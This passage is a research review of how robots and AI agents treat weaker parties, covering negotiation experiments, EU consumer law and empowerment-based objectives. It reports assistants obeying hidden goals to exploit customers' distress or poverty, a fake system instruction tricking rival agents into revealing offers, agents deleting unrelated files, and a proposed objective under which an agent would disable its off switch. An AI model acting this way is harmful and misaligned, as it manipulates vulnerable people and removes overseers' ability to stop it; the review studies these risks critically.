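A robot could move slowly near everyone, or recognise who is there and slow down only for people who need it. How much a low speed limit for everyone disrupts the work depends on the place. A robot that carries linen along a 40 m corridor takes 33 seconds at 1.2 m/s and 67 seconds at 0.6 m/s, and a care home can easily spare the extra half minute. A factory arm that repeats a three-second movement all day would lose up to half its output at half speed. Factories can also control who comes in, so a higher limit is easier to justify there, although a worker with nerve damage may still need a lower one.

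To adapt its force limit to each person, a robot needs reliable recognition of who is nearby and a known safe force for each group, and robots don't yet have either. Research software for cars failed to detect children more often than adults, and the Mainz experiment provides no values for children or frail people. Classifying people can also insult them. When Azeem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how close various people would want a robot to come, its top answer was "far" only for an autistic person. A robot that acted on this answer would keep away from autistic people because of a stereotype.

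In homes, care settings and public places, it is better to set one low limit on force and speed to suit the frailest person likely to be there, much as speed limits for cars are lower near schools and hospitals. The robot can then add a further safety margin based on what it measures. The separation formula already has a term for the person's actual speed, and the force formula can allow for someone who has no room to recoil. A delivery robot can pull over while a scooter is still several metres away and wait until the scooter has passed.

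## What happens when a stronger software agent deals with a weaker party?

A software agent that bargains can harm people through a worse price or a bad contract, and the limits on speed and force that keep robots from injuring people don't prevent this. A tenant whose free phone assistant agrees to a rent that is 60 dollars a month too high can't easily tell, because there is no second negotiation to compare it with. Researchers can make that comparison by running the same deal several times with different agents.

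### A market run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person had a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

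Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Because the models were assigned at random, a consistent difference in results can be attributed to the model. Only the deals from one all-Opus market were carried out with real goods. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey.

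An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

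Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Although they could see both sets of results, only 17 preferred those from Opus, while 11 preferred those from Haiku. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

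These answers don't show as clearly as they seem to that people failed to notice the disadvantage. Someone who gets a bicycle in one market and a soft toy in the other will probably rank the markets by the items, regardless of the prices. The average fairness rating could also hide complaints. If one end of the scale meant that a deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, complaints about Haiku overpaying and underselling would cancel out.

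The experiment has other limits. The volunteers were colleagues at an AI company, the stakes were small, and some asked their agents to be nice. A company dealing with strangers for profit would have more reason to press its advantage than they did. Nobody lost real money because Haiku represented them, since every agent in the market that counted was Opus. The price differences may also overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because the completed trades were not a random sample and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

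### Weak buyers and weak sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and homes. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller's agent received the estimated wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent received the buyer's budget.

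The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller was GPT-3.5, the weakest model overall. Changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in newer models, nearly all of which captured more of the gains as sellers than as buyers. Across six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the larger ones got better deals in both roles.

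To measure the losses from a mismatch between agents, Zhu and colleagues compared seven pairings on 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing. The baseline pairing had DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer, on both sides.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Price compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% higher |
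| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower |

Consumers are usually buyers, and the table shows fairly small losses for buyers, but these can add up. A loss of 2 per cent on a rent of $1,800 is $36 a month, and a large landlord could collect that from every tenant with a weak assistant. Someone selling a used car to a dealer's agent could lose much more. The percentages are rough guides at best, because the average price was about $1.4 million and expensive homes affect them most.

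The weakest agents also made mistakes that average prices don't show. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6 per cent, while most of the others stayed below 3 per cent. Agents went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, so in real use this would mostly hurt people with little to spend. When the budget was ample, some agents revealed it when the seller asked, the seller raised its price towards that figure, and the agent paid more than the listed price.

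An opponent can also trick an agent into revealing what it should keep private. According to MIT Sloan, one entrant in a negotiation competition sent other agents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers, from first to last. The entrant assured them it wouldn't see the answers, and it did very well.

### Contracts that lose money

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a supplier's agent sold goods to a retailer's agent. The goods cost the supplier $30 a unit and sold in the shop for $60, and only the retailer knew whether demand would be high or low. Both agents had instructions to refuse any contract on which they expected a loss. The researchers used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest three accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle three in 0.6 per cent and the strongest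 three in none.

Most of these errors came from retailers' agents that overestimated their revenue. Suppose a retailer orders 40 units to sell at $60 each, and demand averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10. Its agent may multiply 40 by $60 to get $2,400 and agree to pay $2,300 for the order. But the retailer will sell fewer than 40 units when demand is low and can't sell more than 40 when it is high, so expected sales are about 36 units and expected revenue is about $2,160. The retailer therefore loses about $140 on average.

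The 19.2 per cent figure comes from negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself, so it doesn't measure exploitation by stronger agents. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering also account for most of it. GPT-4o-mini accepted loss-making contracts in 36.2 per cent of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the weakest group, does reason, and it accepted them in 2.9 per cent. Outright blunders like these should therefore become rarer as people replace old models.

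A stronger agent can still take a larger share of a deal that benefits both sides. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it kept about 65 per cent of the joint profit. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it kept about 48 per cent. But a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it bargains when the agents come from different companies. Alibaba's top model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) also found that GPT-4.1 mini bargained much worse than GPT-4.1, although the two had similar scores on general tests. So the tenant can't tell from a public ranking of models how well an assistant will negotiate a lease.

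### When the other party is a person

There is less direct evidence on agents bargaining with people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Manning, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), 216 people and several language models played the same trading games. The two groups earned similar totals, but people played only with people and models only with models, so the result doesn't show who would win if they played each other. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled near the midpoint of the possible price range, whereas several small models acting as sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early. A person bargaining with one of those models could have been the stronger party.

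Delegating to an agent may also widen the differences between people. According to Liang and Xu's summary, Imas and colleagues kept the model the same, varied who wrote its instructions, and found that the results amplified the differences between the writers. Anthropic acknowledges that this is in tension with its own finding that instructions mattered little.

The largest real-world test, reported in *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), concerns selling at set prices. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 commercial websites to different versions of the site they were visiting. The trial was designed to decide whether to promote or reject Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's company. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent compared with having no agent. On 20 sites with human chat staff, Javo sold to 11.26 per cent of the visitors who engaged with it, and the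 staff sold to 11.20 per cent.

Javo identified itself as an AI. A filter checked every price and discount against the site's own data, so Javo couldn't charge a confused customer more than anyone else. Javo could still have persuaded that customer to buy something they didn't need. Rates of returns and complaints stayed within preset limits, but these overall rates could miss harm to a small group that seldom complains.

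### People who seem old, poor or confused

A company can give its assistant a goal that customers never see. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether assistants given such a goal use people's difficulties against them. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each and recorded which option each of 15 models recommended without a goal. Then they secretly instructed each model to steer the customer towards the other option.

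In one case, a customer short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no secret goal, but with the secret goal it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as a reason.

The researchers compared each message with one that differed in a single sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". Two other models judged whether each reply used what the customer had disclosed as leverage. The effect of vulnerability is

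(V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where V is the share of replies that did so when the customer was vulnerable and C is the share for the matched customer. The subscript is 1 with the secret goal and 0 without it. If the goal raised V from 2 to 20 per cent and C from 2 to 10 per cent, the effect would be 10 percentage points.

Across the nine open-weight models, the effect was 10.4 points for people short of money and 6.7 for people in distress. For people who said they didn't understand how such things work, it was −3.4, so the models used ignorance as leverage slightly less than knowledge. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. Jiang and colleagues did not test age.

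Twelve of the 15 models, including some of the newest, targeted distress or lack of money. For the newest Gemini model, the effects were 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for lack of money. But GPT-5.4-mini used lack of money as leverage less often than it used plenty of money, and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never followed the secret goal. Developers can therefore prevent this behaviour, or at least make it much rarer.

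The customers were invented and each conversation was a single exchange, so the study doesn't show how many real people would have given in. An experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues cite, suggests that many would. When an adviser based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective, people's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the adviser as helpful.

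Without such a goal, a model can protect people better than a human adviser. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that human advisers endorsed fraudulent investments in 13 to 14 per cent of cases, while seven AI models almost never did. The danger to a confused investor comes largely from whoever writes the AI adviser's instructions.

Age remains the biggest gap in the evidence. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), models sold car options to simulated buyers and could see each buyer's age and income band. The models closed more than 99 per cent of deals, but even the best earned an average of only $6,749, against $14,774 for a simple rule that lowered its price step by step. This low average doesn't rule out that the models charged older buyers more. A better test would have people bargain live with an agent, as in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu,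 Hanaki and Wang, 2026), and change only the age that the agent sees.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from misleading or pressuring consumers into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make. Courts normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer, but if the trader could foresee that it would sway only a group made vulnerable by age, infirmity or credulity, they judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. When deciding whether a trader applied undue pressure, courts also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the person's judgement. An AI assistant that uses a customer's distress to close a sale could fall under this rule.

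The directive doesn't list poverty as a ground for vulnerability, but the AI Act partly fills that gap. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended this. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

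It is unclear whether "significant harm" covers many ordinary losses. The airline's customer would have lost $270, which might be significant for someone who then can't pay the next electricity bill. Rent that is $60 too high is a harder case, though the loss grows every month. The directive is probably the better tool for losses of this size, because its test is whether the practice changed the person's decision, and it sets no minimum harm.

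Neither law treats a weak software agent as a vulnerability. The tenant may be young, healthy and well off, and still lose money because the free assistant bargains badly. The ordinary rules against misleading consumers may apply if the company's agent makes false claims, but European law offers little protection if that agent merely bargains better than the tenant's assistant.

Enforcement is also difficult, because an outsider sees the conversation but not the company's instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained software to distinguish replies that exploit a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk, and it was right 83 per cent of the time. It missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because sympathetic and manipulative replies use similar words. When the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, the software could barely detect whether the company was responsible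 for the sales pressure. A regulator with legal powers could demand the instructions or send in paired test customers.

### Loyalty to the principal

If the property company's agent secretly gave discounts to tenants who seemed poor, it would be spending the company's money without permission. Human agents have a similar duty of loyalty, and it has limits. An estate agent must try to get the seller a good price but may not lie about a leaking roof.

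Some current agents give the other side a margin by accident. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told a seller's agent what the buyer cared about most. The agent understood this but often used it to accommodate the buyer, leaving the buyer better off and the seller worse off. The models in Lei's test were similarly soft on price. Weaker parties can't rely on this, because companies have a strong incentive to fix it. A dependable margin needs either the company's consent, perhaps through an objective that also counts the tenant's interests, or a rule that binds the company.

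Automatic rejection of harmful deals on the weaker party's own side is the easiest measure to reconcile with loyalty, because it protects the person the agent already represents. Ordinary code outside the language model can compare the agreed rent with the limit the tenant entered, and block the signature if the rent is higher. Liang and Xu recommend a similar profit check for firms that use weaker models. The rent check would stop a lease the tenant can't afford, but the tenant would still pay the extra 60 dollars if the rent stayed under the limit.

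The stronger side could also check whether a contract would hurt the weaker one, but it rarely knows enough to tell. In the example with 40 units, no retailer can take in more than $2,400, so a supplier's agent could refuse any higher payment as an obvious mistake. At $2,300, a retailer with high demand makes $100 and one with low demand loses $140, and the supplier can't tell which it is dealing with. An agent that refused every contract that might hurt the other side would also turn down deals that both firms wanted.

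The stronger party loses some sales to cooling-off periods, but a law can impose them on all its competitors too, and its agent can then follow the law without being disloyal. EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, although the rule excludes residential leases. The right only helps people who use it. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) reports a market simulation in which language models played people renting cars, and each contract included an extra that the renter could cancel online before a deadline. Renters without an assistant cancelled in time on only 36 per cent of rentals, although they read contract terms on most days. The figure was 97 per cent with an assistant that could cancel for them and 93 per cent with one that could only advise.

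Real people would probably do worse alone than those simulated renters, because hardly anyone reads contract terms. Sellers can also obstruct cancellation. When renters had to cancel by phone, even those with an assistant succeeded only 13 per cent of the time. A cooling-off period for leases would help tenants most if they could cancel with one click and an independent tool compared their rent with that of similar flats during the period. Without that comparison, tenants might not notice an overcharge within the 14 days, because nothing in the lease would reveal it.

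Disclosing how well a property company's agent bargains would do the company little harm, because it doesn't reveal the lowest rent the company would accept. The AI Act already requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but not how good it is. A tenant would learn little even from the model's name, given how badly Qwen3-Max did as a seller. A useful label would give a result from standard test negotiations, such as "pays on average 2 per cent more than the best assistant". Tenants should see this label before choosing an assistant, but the property company's agent should not, because it could then press harder on tenants with weak assistants.

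A label helps only people who can get a better agent. Where one marketplace supplies both agents, it could give both sides the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets. In other markets, a public body or a tenants' association could provide a strong assistant. Sellers might then raise prices for people without one. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, assistants that could act for their users saved those users $8.70 a day after sellers had adjusted their prices, and spending by people without an assistant hardly changed. The result depended on how sellers set their fees, so it might not hold in a real housing market.

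A duty not to exploit a detected error conflicts most directly with loyalty to the company, because the company gives up exactly what the tenant would have lost. Yet courts have long imposed a version of this duty on people. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per piece, which made the total far too low. The court refused to enforce the contract because the buyer must have realised the mistake. Software agents make the same kind of mistake, as when GPT-4o-mini entered a price per unit instead of the total payment in four of Liang and Xu's negotiations.

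The rule is harder to apply when no person notices the error. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. Singapore's highest court let the trades stand. Because the software was deterministic, the majority looked at what its programmer knew, and he hadn't expected anyone to trade by mistake. A language model, by contrast, may write in its reasoning that the other side has confused a weekly rent with a monthly one. If the law considers only what people at the company using the model knew, the company benefits from not reading that reasoning.

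A workable duty would require the agent to point out an apparent mistake about the terms, such as the wrong unit, a misplaced decimal point or a limit the tenant's assistant has misread, and wait for confirmation before it signs. The company would lose only windfalls that a court might take away anyway. The agent could still hold out for a high rent against an assistant that concedes too early, because bargaining badly isn't a mistake about the terms. The tenant would therefore still lose most of the 60 dollars, and the best protection against such a loss is a better assistant.

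## Can care for weaker parties be written into an agent's goal?

Speed caps, force limits and a duty to point out a misplaced decimal all restrain an agent from outside. A designer can also change the agent's goal so that the agent scores worse when it leaves someone else worse off. The cost terms for risk in vehicle planners are already a narrow version of this. Researchers have proposed broader versions for agents that learn their behaviour, but have tested most only in tiny simulated worlds.

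In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, tries actions, receives rewards and learns the behaviour that earns the most reward in total. If the reward covers only the agent's own task, the agent's effects on others don't count. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built a simulated workshop in which two agents each have to make a box. They need a key to enter the factory, there is only one, and they lose a point for every step. An agent trained only on its own task makes its box and leaves with the key, because returning it would mean losing one more point. The second agent never gets into the factory and ends up 90 points worse off than if the first had returned the key.

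The first agent does not aim to obstruct anyone. Software agents can do similar damage on a real computer. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes an ordinary request but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. Because the task is done, the user may never look for the damage.

### Adding other people's rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add a share of the other agents' rewards to the first agent's own. With one other agent acting at the same time, the reward at each step is

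r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂,

where r₁ is the agent's own reward and r₂ is the reward it expects the other to have received. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. If the others arrive only after the agent has finished, it gets a final bonus that depends on s′, the state in which it leaves the world:

bonus = γα₂ × Σ P(V)V(s′).

Each V is a value function, an estimate of how much reward someone could earn from that state onward. P(V) is the probability that V is the correct estimate, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less.

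The table shows what happened in the workshop when both agents worked at once, with α₁ fixed at 1.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and gains the second 90, so the first agent will return it if 90α₂ exceeds 1, where α₂ is the weight it gives the second agent's interests relative to its own. A weight of 2 per cent is enough. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8, which leaves the pair no better off. In a version where the second agent arrives later, a high α₂ led the first to carry extra wood to the factory, although the next agent could have fetched it with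 the same effort or less. Most of the benefit came from returning the key, so a designer may not need to make an agent selfless to protect weaker parties.

A selfless agent may not seem considerate. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), people gave the lowest rating for considerateness to the car that served only the human driver's reward. After the human changed lanes, that car didn't move into the free lane, and it seemed to act at random.

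The bonus can also depend on the worst outcome instead of the average. In another small scenario, an agent has to leave a doll somewhere for one of several others. Under the average rule, it puts the doll closer to most of them. The worst-case rule does most for an isolated weak party, because the agent shortens the trip for whoever is furthest away. A third rule penalises only losses compared with the start, so the agent leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would harm one of the others.

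Designers can give each agent its own coefficient, but this can backfire. One fairness formula multiplies each agent's expected return by its coefficient and then maximises the lowest result. Suppose a weak party expects 5 and a strong one 8. Doubling the weak party's coefficient raises its result to 10, so the strong party now counts as worse off. A high coefficient can also burden a third party. When one agent weighted a neighbour with a garden heavily, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, and another agent had to walk the long way round.

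Designers can penalise an agent for earning more reward than others. In the two-player grid games of *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), agents with this penalty gave away apples significantly more often than agents without it.

### Keeping other people's options open

An agent can reward itself for another's success only if it has some idea of what the other wants. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoid this by rewarding a helper for the variety of situations another agent can reach. Their reasoning is that most goals are easier to achieve with more options open. The simplest measure counts the states the other agent can reach within n steps. Where counting is impractical, the helper can use entropy,

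H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that the other agent will be in state s after n steps. Four equally likely states give 2 bits and two give 1 bit. The quickest version looks only one step ahead and uses the entropy of the other agent's next action.

In the first test, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. With a long enough look-ahead, the helper learned to stand there, and the other agent walked through to reach an apple. In the second test, the apple lay in a dead end. A helper with a long look-ahead kept out of the way, but one with a short look-ahead and a high weight on the future blocked the entrance. Because a dead end offers few options, blocking it preserved the other agent's choices, but it also kept that agent from the apple it wanted.

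Two larger tests went better. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and a helper rewarded only for how much choice its partner had did about as well as one that shared its partner's reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected a fleeing agent better than helpers that received the fleeing agent's reward, probably because choice gave them feedback at every step instead of only after a capture. But Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated choice in both games directly from the other agent's decision rule, which a robot can't observe directly in a person.

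The one-step measure would also be misleading for some vulnerable people. Someone who knows exactly where to go has a predictable next step and therefore low entropy, while a confused person who might wander in any direction has high entropy. A helper using this measure alone could conclude that the confused person has more choice.

Empowerment is a related measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between those actions and the later state, or how much knowing one can reveal about the other. If chance plays no part, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight rooms has 3 bits, and a locked door that leaves only two rooms reduces this to 1 bit. *AvE* (2020) introduced an approximation that takes less computation and tried it with real people. Franzmeyer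 and colleagues reported results for this approximation at three look-aheads, and at each one it failed the door test, the dead-end test, or both.

### Counting the last option most

Suppose an agent can add 3 options for someone who has 20, or 1 option for someone who has 2. It would help the first person if its goal were to maximise the plain sum of options, but the second if its goal were to maximise the sum of their logarithms. Logarithms measure proportional gains, and the second person's gain would be ln(3/2) = 0.405, compared with ln(23/20) = 0.140 for the first.

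Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, favour the second person even more strongly. They first score each person's power as

X = Σ p(g)^ζ,

where p(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they wanted to, and the sum covers every goal they might have. They set ζ to 2, which makes reliable options count for more. Four destinations that each depend on a lift working half the time give 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as one destination the person can always reach.

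The agent's reward at each moment is then

U = −(Σ 1/X^ξ)^η,

with the sum taken over people. The exponent ξ controls aversion to inequality between people. The exponent η discourages large swings in power over time and doesn't affect which choice wins in the example. With ξ at 1, a person's contribution to the sum is 1/X, and the agent gains by making it smaller.

| Measure | 3 options added to 20 | 1 option added to 2 |
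|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of logarithms | 0.140 | 0.405 |
| Reduction in 1/X | 0.007 | 0.167 |

With logarithms, 10 extra options for the first person would count as much as 1 extra option for the second. Under the third measure, no number of extra options for the first person would count as much, because even unlimited options could reduce that person's 1/X by only 0.05.

This rule also protects a person's last real choice. Someone who drops from two options to one adds 0.5 to the sum, and no single other person who already has two options can gain enough to offset that. Two people can offset it if each goes from two options to five, because each then lowers the sum by 0.3. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that the rule protects one person against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who already have two options. Protecting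 one resident against a thousand neighbours therefore requires a ξ of about 10, which is close to maximin over options.

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective on a small grid with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the human wanted to go. With only one human, there was no inequality to reduce, so the experiment didn't test the part of the formula that favours weaker people. The 2026 paper adds proofs but no experiments.

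### Knowing what matters to someone else

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how an agent would acquire a realistic set of value functions. If the designers of a delivery robot based its value functions on people who walk, the robot would incur almost no penalty for blocking a kerb ramp, because walkers can step off the kerb anywhere. People's rewards may also be on different scales, and there is no agreed method for converting between them.

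An agent that counts people's options doesn't have to guess what each person wants, but its designer still has to decide what counts as one option. If each of 20 coffee brands counts as one option and the only step-free route to a clinic also counts as one, a person who can buy any of the coffees but can't reach the clinic will look powerful. Heitzig and Potham list the choice of goals and the level of detail in the agent's model among the things that could go wrong. A designer could reduce this problem by asking the people affected which options they can't do without, though the agent would then no longer be neutral about goals.

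### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent that gives one person more choices may leave someone else with fewer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops an empowerment method for a single person, warns designers to consider carefully whose empowerment they maximise. It also points out that anyone could reverse the sign of the objective and train an agent to reduce a person's empowerment.

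Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured the effect on bystanders. They generated 400 layouts on a grid of five by five squares, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. They defined the bystander's loss as

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's empowerment over a whole run. The table shows how often D was positive, depending on whether the assistant maximised the user's empowerment or worked out the user's goal and pursued it.

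| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Freezing stopped the bystander for three turns. An assistant that pursued the user's goal froze the bystander repeatedly, probably because it treated their movements as interference. An assistant that maximised empowerment expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them.

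Most people would call some of these losses a failure to help rather than harm, because they are measured against an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, but the trained one left it there because freeing the bystander never helped the user. The distinction between harming and failing to help matters less for a wheelchair user stuck behind a parked delivery robot, since only the robot can clear the way.

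Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the joint objective increased it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum weighted the two people equally. An inequality-averse sum would give more weight to whoever had fewer options. The user would sometimes lose even more, though, and a company selling the assistant might not accept that.

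### Deciding for people

A goal of protecting someone's choices can turn into control over them. According to Heitzig and Potham, an agent with their objective would offer a person about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves their goal. With ζ at 2, someone with a β of 2 gets about six options and someone with a β of 1 about two. A short list may suit a person with dementia who is overwhelmed by a long one. But if the agent underestimates someone, it takes options away, and the person may never learn what it left out.

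Other consequences are easier to defend. If a person gives or confirms the wrong command one time in ten, the agent in the 2026 version of the theory asks for one confirmation before it obeys. This raises the person's chance of getting what they want, after a small deduction for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. The agent would also withhold dangerous objects, as a careful relative might, unless it expected the person to use them safely.

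The treatment of off switches is harder to accept. The agent would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because the person would lose its help for good. It might also disable the pause button if the person had much more power with the agent than without it. Someone who can't get out of bed without a robot depends on it most, so they are among the most likely to lose the ability to stop it. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure such effects are undesirable, since the agent would disable a button only when that increased human power as the formula measures it. But the formula could be wrong or the robot could be malfunctioning, and a person in bed has no other way to escape, so a stop button should work whatever the agent's objective is.

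Current assistants can take over people's decisions without such an objective. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations, found that assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions and that users appeared to follow these scripts word for word.

### Pretending to be weak

The more an agent favours weaker parties, the more others gain by seeming weak. If the agent measures benefit by the reduction in 1/X, one extra option for someone who has 20 is worth 1/20 − 1/21 = 0.0024. If that person convinces the agent that they have only 2, the extra option appears to be worth 0.167, or 70 times as much. If the agent uses logarithms instead, the apparent value rises about eightfold, and if it uses a plain sum, the value doesn't change.

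The closest experiment involves exploitation but no pretence. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) had simulated agents play 100 rounds of a game in which each could cooperate or defect. In one pairing, the first agent weighted its partner's welfare at 0.6, while the partner gave no weight to the first agent's. The first agent kept cooperating while its partner kept defecting, and it scored 5 points less than its partner in every round. An agent that gives others the same consideration however they behave can therefore lose heavily even to a partner that doesn't deceive it.

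Demanding proof of weakness would stop some cheats, but it would also exclude people who can't supply it, such as a small child or someone too confused to explain a disability. The check should be stricter when a cheat could gain more. A pedestrian who fakes a limp gains a few seconds from a passing car, so the car doesn't need proof. A buyer's software agent that pretends to be a weak model to win discounts could repeat the trick thousands of times. A seller could tie those discounts to facts it can verify, or limit each buyer's total discount.

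### Trials with language models

Researchers have begun to try parts of these ideas with language models. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write only what the programmer would predictably have written next, and then to stop. From each sample program, they took the longest continuation for which

−log₂ p < η,

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the whole continuation and η is a threshold. The assistant thus handles routine code and leaves the next real decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred it to an untrained assistant whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, or word fragments. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent of the other's.

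The other assistant's suggestions were nearly twice as long, so some participants may simply have preferred shorter ones. In simulations, though, the trained assistant outperformed one limited to 10 tokens. The study provides little evidence about weaker parties, because each assistant served one programmer and nobody else shared the files.

Training can also change a model's moral priorities. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on choices calculated from self-interested and moral utility functions. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to shift a model towards utilitarian or duty-based choices, but had little success with virtue ethics.

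Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models would protect another agent at their own expense. In the controlled version, a model could answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a cost k to find out which of its partner's options was unsafe. Helping was always better for the team, but it paid the model itself only if

α > 0.35 + k,

where α is its share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to helping almost exactly at that point. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3 per cent of the cases where doing so didn't pay, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9 per cent, though both understood the payoffs perfectly. The share α works much like a caring coefficient, so a designer could probably make a model like Sol more considerate by changing its stated goal.

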